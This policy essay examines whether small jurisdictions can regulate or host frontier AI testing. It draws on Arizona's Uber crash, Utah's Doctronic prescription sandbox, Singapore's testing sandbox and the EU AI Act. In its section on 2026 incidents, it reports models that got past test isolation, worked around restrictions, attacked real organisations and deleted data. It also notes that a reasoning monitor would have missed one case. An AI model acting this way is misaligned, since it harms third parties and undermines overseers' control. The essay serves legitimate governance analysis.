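The most important question about a crypto exchange is whether it has the assets it owes, and an accountant with the right powers can answer it. A regulator judging a frontier model has to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, whether its safeguards would hold against a determined user, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Experts disagree about how to answer these questions, even with full access to the model.

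Staff would be the first difficulty. Suppose an island hires ten people who can evaluate frontier models, at £200,000 each to compete with what developers pay. Their salaries would cost £2 million a year, twice the first-year budget of the Isle of Man's National AI Office, and computing time would add to that. The island could instead hire outside evaluators and charge the developer for them, but it would still need at least a few officials who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

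Even a well-funded regulator needs access to a developer's models and records. The Estonian unit read documents and never learned that the assets were missing. An AI regulator that receives only a developer's own test results is in much the same position. It needs to run its own tests, including on versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and to see records of training and past incidents. El Salvador's agency has already given up much of this access, since its rules bar it from demanding a registered firm's model weights or ordering an outside audit of them. A host country could write better rules, but it would have to enforce them against a company that can move its business to another country.

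That makes independence the hardest requirement for a small host to meet. ESMA found that Malta had the staff it needed, but Malta still approved a firm too soon. The imbalance between company and host would be far greater with a frontier developer. Anthropic's valuation in July 2026 was more than a hundred times the annual output of the Cayman Islands. If one such company paid half of a regulator's budget, officials would risk their colleagues' jobs by delaying a release. Funding the regulator from general taxes, giving its head a fixed term and requiring it to publish the reasons for each approval would help, but the government would still want to keep its largest taxpayer.

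*When the framework doesn't fit*, by Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, is the best account of governing AI in a place this small. It describes a jurisdiction of 89,000 people with a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein considers it illogical to build one at that scale. Cayman plans to equip existing bodies, mainly the financial regulator and the ombudsman, to handle AI risks in their own fields. It also borrows expertise through a network that includes officials in Singapore, Malta and the Isle of Man. Its advantage is speed, because everyone who has to decide can meet in one room and test an approach within months.

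Deasey-Weinstein also points out that the EU has struggled with its own law. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, and only 8 of 27 member states had named a single point of contact. If a bloc that set aside roughly €1 billion falls behind, copying its law is unlikely to work for Cayman. Deasey-Weinstein thinks small states should get proper funding to build expertise and should serve as testing grounds for new approaches, but denies asking for a lower standard.

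This argument is persuasive for AI used within Cayman. If a local bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the financial regulator already knows the bank, can check a thousand of its decisions for unfair refusals, and can order it to stop, all without knowing how the model was trained. The argument does not extend to licensing a frontier developer whose users live abroad, and Deasey-Weinstein doesn't claim that it does. Having everyone in one room helps a government decide quickly, but it doesn't add to what they know about the model. The Bahamian commission had FTX's founders close at hand for more than a year before the exchange collapsed.

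A small regulator could rely on tests by a larger state's institute and refuse any model that has not passed them. Enforcing another state's judgement is worthwhile work that a small regulator could manage. But a developer that had already satisfied the larger state would gain little from the small jurisdiction's licence, and one that had failed the tests would have to look for a jurisdiction with less strict requirements.

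## What AI trials in permissive places have taught

Some permissive places have already let companies test AI on their residents, so there is direct evidence of how such trials go. Outsiders can't easily check all five conditions for a useful experiment, but the public record usually shows whether the harm stayed contained, whether anyone published the results, and whether other governments used the lessons.

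### Uber moves its tests to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing. The permit cost $150 and obliged companies to train their test drivers and to report crashes and any time a driver had to take over. Uber argued that the law didn't cover its cars because a person still sat behind the wheel. A week later California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and the state required no special permit. Arizona has about seven million people, but its market is much smaller than California's, and it was competing for the same companies.

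On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent but didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the person in the driver's seat if braking could no longer prevent the crash. That person had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

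The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing failures. Uber had turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down before hitting her. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight". Arizona had no process for judging whether a company's tests were safe before they began.

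California's permit rules might not have prevented Herzberg's death, since they didn't require a second operator either. But state officials would have received regular reports on how the cars performed and could have withdrawn Uber's permit. Waymo was testing in the Phoenix suburbs under the same Arizona rules and had no fatal crash there in those years, so Uber's own practices probably mattered more than its choice of state. The two may be connected, though, because a company that leaves a state rather than apply for a $150 permit is more likely than most to need supervision. Jurisdictions that don't vet companies will tend to attract ones like this.

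### What changed after the crash

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their own road tests for a time. Uber closed its Arizona programme that May and about 300 people lost their jobs, so Arizona also lost much of what it had hoped to gain by hosting the tests. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In 2019 an industry group that included Uber and several carmakers published guidance on how to choose, train and supervise test drivers.

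Arizona changed the least. The NTSB wanted the state to require companies to explain in an application how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before issuing a permit. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that Arizona had done neither. A 2021 law mostly codified the state's existing approach, under which companies themselves certify that their driverless cars can obey traffic law.

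California had already approved rules that let companies with a separate permit test cars with nobody inside, and these took effect two weeks after Herzberg died. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Officials said Cruise had withheld footage. The federal road safety regulator began requiring crash reports in 2021, a weaker step than the compulsory safety assessments the NTSB had asked for.

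The harm from Uber's self-driving car crash in Tempe was local, but Elaine Herzberg, who was killed, had not agreed to take part in a test. The public learned what went wrong mainly because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither Uber nor Arizona controlled, had the power to investigate. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the agency released more than 400 pages of documents. Uber and its competitors made more use of the lessons than Arizona did.

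### How Utah waives a rule

Utah, a state of about 3.5 million people, offers AI companies temporary relief from its rules in return for supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, explains the procedure in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company describes its product, the people who would use it and the state rule that blocks it. For a medical product, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review the proposal, and most applicants have to revise it several times. The head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign any agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, and the office can end it at any time.

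The relief covers only the state's own enforcement. A patient can still sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance that covers AI or show that it can pay claims itself. This relief is much narrower than El Salvador's liability protections. Utah also publishes each agreement. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how officials watch the trials to work out which rules the state needs.

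Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. Utah's best-known trial therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to act.

### The Doctronic trial

In January 2026, Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video service with human doctors, began a trial that lets an AI system renew prescriptions for Utah residents. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system can renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

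A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If the case is straightforward, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one at any point. The agreement sets out three phases:

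| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | When they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

This resembles Bermuda's staged licence for crypto firms, and it limits harm well in the first phase. But the first two phases include too few patients to find rare errors reliably. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000. There is about a 78% chance that no such mistake would occur among the first 250 patients, and about a 29% chance that none would occur among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. In that case, doctors would stop checking most cases before anyone had discovered the fault.

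Utah's Doctronic agreement waives the ban on unlicensed practice. In it, the state's licensing division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI approved, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public, which is that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched" and that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order. The patient keeps the right to sue, but the named doctor has less reason to fear losing their licence.

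### What the first months showed

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

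The state published five months of results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined a case on clinical grounds, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

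These results are encouraging, but they don't yet justify removing the doctors. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could notice missing answers but would struggle to spot false ones. Only disagreements received a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, reports a fairer comparison, in which clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

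Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark. A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's published figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, since the two companies' drugs and methods of counting may differ, but it does show how much the choice of pass mark matters.

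### Objections, and what Utah changed

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused the next day in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In another letter to the board, Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without clear and independently validated evidence of safety.

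The trial continued, but the objections seem to have had an effect. The board's working group on AI dates from this dispute. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should have to consult a patient's health records, and the state's slides list better requirements on records among the changes to the trial. Officials also removed two drugs from the trial, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

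The most useful change was to require 250 renewals for each group of medicines, plus the office's approval, before Doctronic can leave the first phase. Originally it needed only 250 renewals in total. Because the list of drugs runs from vitamin E to blood thinners such as apixaban, 250 uneventful renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets could have ended advance checks on blood thinners.

Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it overly cautious. The article also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that is correct, it would be a large relaxation of the original agreement, which requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

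Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new trials in October that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review. They include acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time. The slides mention about 40 further proposals, a heavy load for an office that also has to audit existing trials.

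On 24 November the office published a draft law on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that any system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate only under a sandbox agreement. The clinician would have to review each patient's specific output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample wouldn't count. By that definition, the second and third phases of the Doctronic trial involve no meaningful review, so Doctronic's system would have to stay in the sandbox. Agreements currently last three years at most, and legislators would have to decide what happens to a successful system after that.

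The draft also rules out any waiver of malpractice liability. It treats whoever controls such a system, including its developer, as a health care provider whom patients can sue for the full amount. So Utah's trials seem to be leading to a stricter liability law than many critics of sandboxes would expect. The draft isn't final and doesn't yet have a bill number.

Utah does fairly well on all three questions. The patients are residents who have agreed to take part, the state publishes its agreements and some results, and later agreements contain better terms than the first. Other states may copy the regulatory relief more readily than the safeguards, and a company that dislikes Utah's 98% pass mark could look for a state without one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, pointed to similar programmes in Texas and Wyoming.

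### Singapore tests without waiving rules

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox helps companies test AI products but doesn't exempt them from any rules. It grew out of a pilot that the government and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit the government set up, began in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered took part.

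The testers examined finished applications rather than the underlying models. A hospital needs to know whether its tool leaves an important finding out of a summary, and a model's score on a general medical exam doesn't measure that. The organisers, who published a report and case studies in May 2025, found that testers first had to work out which failures mattered in each setting, and that suitable test data rarely existed. Testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Many used a second AI model to grade the answers, a method the organisers recommended using with skill and caution.

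The government used these lessons in a draft testing guide for applications built on language models. The guide covers made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to manipulation. In July 2025 the government turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox and extended it to AI agents.

Singapore is probably the clearest example of a small jurisdiction producing test methods that others can use. Testing a hospital's tool on old records puts no patient at risk, and anyone can read the methods. But participation is voluntary and companies have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing results out of a case study, so the published material is much better evidence of how to test an AI product than of how often such products fail.

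### Ninety sandboxes and a European requirement

The Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that studies how governments manage data, counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries in 2026. These range from supervised waivers of rules to assistance with testing, and the count doesn't show how many have completed a trial or published the results.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or share one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to push it back into 2027. Spain started early, selecting 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. It later published compliance guides that drew on this work, so firms outside the sandbox could benefit too.

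Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that these sandboxes can't relax the Act's rules. But the advice officials give could vary between countries. For example, officials in one country might tell a company that makes software for ranking job applicants that one bias test before launch is enough, while those in another want a new test every quarter. The company could then choose the first country and sell throughout the EU. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and notes that governments want early sandboxes partly to make their countries attractive places to launch AI businesses.

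Companies may also choose not to join a sandbox. Completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies with the Act, and participants must show officials confidential material. Following a recognised technical standard may be simpler. Ahern's two worries are somewhat in tension, since firms are unlikely to shop among sandboxes that offer them little. Officials who want to fill a new programme could ease that tension by giving more generous advice.

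### Better-funded firms or better rules

Most of the evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from finance, where Britain opened the first one in 2016 and regulators elsewhere copied it. The British regulator reported that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in its first group moved towards a wider launch. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the British sandbox. Investors presumably like the lower regulatory risk, but the regulator chose which firms to admit, and promising firms would have raised more money anyway.

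None of this shows that customers were safer or that the rules improved. A firm might raise money because a regulator has tested its product carefully, or because investors expect the regulator to go easy on a firm it has publicly backed. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and mixed findings on whether they increase competition. Sandboxes also take up a lot of officials' time to help a few chosen firms.

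Showing that a sandbox improved the rules requires tracing a change in the law to a finding from a trial, then checking whether the new law worked better than the old one. Utah has come closest to the first step. The changes to Doctronic's terms responded to identifiable problems, and the draft law addresses questions the trial raised, such as what counts as a doctor's review. Nobody can check yet whether the new law works better, because the legislature hasn't passed it.

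### Products built on models

No sandbox in Arizona, Utah, Singapore or the EU is publicly known to have tested a frontier model for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Utah's current trials all concern clinical products, Singapore's sandbox tests applications, and the EU's sandboxes mainly serve providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software. These programmes can show that a product built on a frontier model works well in one narrow job. But checking that a model renews blood-pressure prescriptions correctly would not reveal whether it could also write an effective cyberattack.

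Singapore has tested models more directly outside its sandbox. In a 2024 exercise, participants from nine Asian countries probed four language models, including Anthropic's Claude, for cultural stereotypes. Developers, the evaluators they invite, and government institutes in Britain and the United States do most of the testing for severe risks, including tests in which models have reached outside systems. A developer generally doesn't need permission to run such a test on its own computers, so a jurisdiction that offers temporary waivers has little to offer it.

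## Whether harm from frontier model tests stays in the host state

The self-driving cars that Uber tested in Arizona could only hit people on Arizona's roads, but a frontier model can cause harm outside the state where it is tested. If a developer tests a model on internet-connected computers in Abu Dhabi or on the Isle of Man, the model can enter a company's systems in Ohio as easily as systems nearby.

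A model's weights are also a large file. If a thief, or in principle the model itself, copied them to another country, the host state couldn't stop the copy even by switching off every computer on its soil. *Claude 4 You*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's 2025 announcement that it had adopted security measures to make its weights harder to steal. No developer is publicly known to have lost control of its weights during a test, but in 2026 several learned that their models had entered other organisations' systems.

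### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents ran on two of its own models (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions four other services without naming them.

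Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth in a longer assessment of its models' behaviour. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company knew. While trying to complete the exercises, the models attacked real organisations.

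The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, from its own test of Claude Mythos 5. In this case, the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

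In October Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These reports don't add up to a reliable total, because an "incident" can be one run of a test or several. Anthropic's first four incidents involved seven runs, four of them against the same company.

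### How long detection took

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but most of the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents did not notice theirs. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. It told the affected organisations three days later, and neither of the two it could reach at first had detected anything. The fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, because the first search had missed it.

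That first search covered about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic later widened it to roughly 481 million transcripts, and an automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found no other case as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, the review would have taken one person about 77 working years, or an office of ten nearly eight years. A small host would therefore have to rely on AI tools to check a developer's records, and those tools might be the developer's own.

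A rule requiring developers to report incidents within 24 hours would not have helped in January, because Anthropic didn't know there was anything to report. A developer that knows about an incident may also fail to report it. Soares says OpenAI didn't file a report required by the EU's AI Act about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

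### What OpenAI changed, and what a host could check

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that, and promised closer monitoring and stronger isolation. In September a research model nevertheless gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

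OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs offline, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects a model online, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A host state could make such safeguards a condition of letting a developer train or test there. Some would be much easier to check than others:

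| Safeguard | How a host could check it | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Try to reach the outside from the machines the model uses, before and during the run | Whether the model could find a route the inspectors missed |
| Automatic stop if a model gets online | Open a harmless connection without warning and see whether the run stops | Whether the system would notice an unfamiliar route |
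| Halt within 35 seconds | Order a halt without warning and time it | Whether anyone would know when to order one |
| Monitoring of the model's behaviour | Run records of past incidents through the monitor | Whether it would catch a new kind of behaviour |
| Written safety argument | Ask outside experts to attack it | Whether the experts had missed something |

The first three checks need network engineers, whom a small host can hire, and the computers are in its territory. The last two need specialists whom larger states also struggle to find. For example, a monitor Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the model's surroundings as simulated.

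A host could borrow some of that expertise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, although OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November OpenAI also began letting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site (see OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A host could insist on assessors like these and on seeing their findings.

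Defenders of small hosts could fairly point out that leniency on a remote island had nothing to do with the 2026 incidents. The developers were all American, and one test belonged to a British government institute. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An island that sent an engineer to check the isolation before each test might well have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, if it also checked outside partners' machines. Such checks might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which got past controls that were in place.

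Stricter isolation may make tests less realistic by cutting off internet access. A developer would have to value the host's power supply or reputation enough to accept the inspections.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests

A developer would have little reason to take its tests abroad if the rules at home didn't apply to them. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model that the developer hasn't yet placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the exemption applies when a model leaves a supposedly sealed environment and affects real systems (MLex, 2026).

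The European Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage severe risks from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. It told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escaped models.

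*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined the question before the incidents. The Act separately exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because a model the developer also means to sell has a second purpose. EU chemicals law similarly has lighter rules for laboratory research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, but the research must take place under controlled conditions, and a model loose on the internet would not meet that requirement.

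The exemption for testing is more useful to developers. On Pistillo's reading, the Act arguably covers a model once the developer uses it internally, but not the tests before that. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's records during a test. The break-in would arguably be exempt if the developer's staff had not yet started using the model for everyday work. The same break-in would arguably be covered after they had, though the harm to the hospital would be no different. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also refers to a provider's own use "in the Union", so a model used only by employees in California fits it less easily, though Pistillo identifies other ways the Act might apply.

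*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they never release falls outside the EU AI Act. It notes that an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report that attack, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

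The Commission's inquiries, which began with requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, could settle some of this. In October *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. By 6 December the Commission had still sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that disagreed would presumably invoke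 the exemption in court.

If the exemption holds, a developer can run a test in Paris that it might otherwise have run in El Salvador. American rules on such tests are also fairly light. California's law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but mostly lets them write their own plans. A developer would gain much more from a lenient host if the EU or the United States required permission for dangerous tests.

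### How the possible losses compare

People have so far lost far more money through gambling and crypto hubs than they seem to have lost through the model tests. Full Tilt Poker and Zondacrypto each fell hundreds of millions of dollars short of what they owed. In the case whose impact Anthropic initially judged most serious, a model took credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data, and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful software to a public software library, and it ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour before the library removed it.

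These small impacts were partly luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but when researchers re-ran the test from earlier points, it mostly carried on. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

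A regulator can also limit losses in advance much more easily when a firm holds customers' money:

| Activity | What limits the loss | What victims can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A crypto exchange with at most 5,000 customers and $5,000 each | The cap of $25 million | Whatever assets the exchange kept separate |
| An online casino | Players' deposits, though addiction can cost them much more | Stakes, if they can find the operator's money |
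| A self-driving car on a public road | The number of people near the car | Compensation, but not a life |
| A model test without an outside connection | The isolation, for as long as it holds | Little to recover unless the isolation fails |
| A model test with internet access | No known limit | Compensation, if they can identify the developer and it can pay |

OpenAI itself plans for larger losses. Its governance framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

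A host can learn little about such rare events from a short record. Suppose that of every 1,000 tests, 990 cause no harm, nine cause $1 million of damage each, and one causes $10 billion. The average loss is about $10 million per test. But there is about a 90% chance that the first 100 tests would not include the disaster, and a host with a typical record of that kind would estimate the average loss at around $9,000. If the host made each developer deposit $100 million to compensate victims, the deposit would fully cover any of the $1 million accidents but only 1% of the damage from the disaster.

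## How large states and international bodies can limit arbitrage

A host that can't foresee a rare disaster, or collect a deposit large enough to pay for the damage, is unlikely to set adequate conditions on its own. Most of the pressure has to come from governments that control something the developer or the host needs. They can restrict sales in their own markets, limit the supply of chips and computing, or make it harder for the host to do business abroad. Governments have used all of these measures against small jurisdictions in other industries, with mixed results.

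### Conditions on market access

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Since 2014, British gambling law has similarly applied to operators in Gibraltar that serve British customers.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, as Stanciuc notes. For a developer with yearly sales of $40 billion, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. If a fifth of those sales are European, losing access to that market would cost it $8 billion a year in sales, so the power to withdraw a model is the stronger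 threat.

A rule for one market can also change what companies do elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out the conditions under which EU standards spread this way without a treaty. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. The regulator needs the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which can leave. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make separate versions.

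Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer usually trains a model once for all its customers, so a duty to remove dangerous biological data before training would affect users everywhere. But the developer can switch off a feature only for European users, or delay a launch in Europe by six months. Rules about how developers train models should therefore spread more easily than rules about what users may do with them.

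In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the AI Act before it passed. They expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products abroad and other governments to copy parts of the law. They thought both were most likely for the Act's "high-risk" products, which the Commission estimated in its proposal at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. A maker of medical software, for example, could keep a non-compliant version only by splitting its product early in development and then maintaining two sets of code. Siegmann and Anderljung expected less effect on credit scoring, where products already differ by region.

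The forecast assumed that the EU would keep its rules strict. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in 2024, it said the law could set a global standard, a claim that *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* calls self-congratulatory. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on amendments to the Act, including the delays to its high-risk duties. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's overall structure survived, though many of the changes were significant.

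The pressure on the EU to loosen its AI rules came mostly from the United States, the digital industry and some member governments, not from small hosts. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* adds that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen by a third in two years, to €151 million a year, and that Poland and Denmark were among the governments favouring deregulation. Market access is a strong tool against a small host such as El Salvador, which could not have threatened the EU with tariffs, but it is much weaker against a large home state that takes its developers' side.

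### Models that stay inside the company

Conditions on sales have the least effect on a model that the developer uses but never sells. This gap is serious because developers often keep their strongest models in-house for a while. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

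The AI Act may still cover such models. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that courts use to interpret a law) treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely use a model without connecting it to the code, tools and computers it needs to do useful work, and Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for applying the Act. But the same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

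The Act also covers systems run abroad if someone uses their output in the EU. Suppose an American developer runs a system in Abu Dhabi that designs training methods for its next model. The Act arguably applies if the developer's staff in Dublin use those designs. The developer could avoid this rule by having only its staff in California use them, and it could also invoke the research exemption.

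Pistillo warns that leaving general-purpose models out would distort enforcement, since the Act would still cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. Even if the courts prevented that, the Commission would struggle to check how a developer was using computers in the Gulf, though the company that owns those computers is in a better position to know.

### Chips and cloud providers

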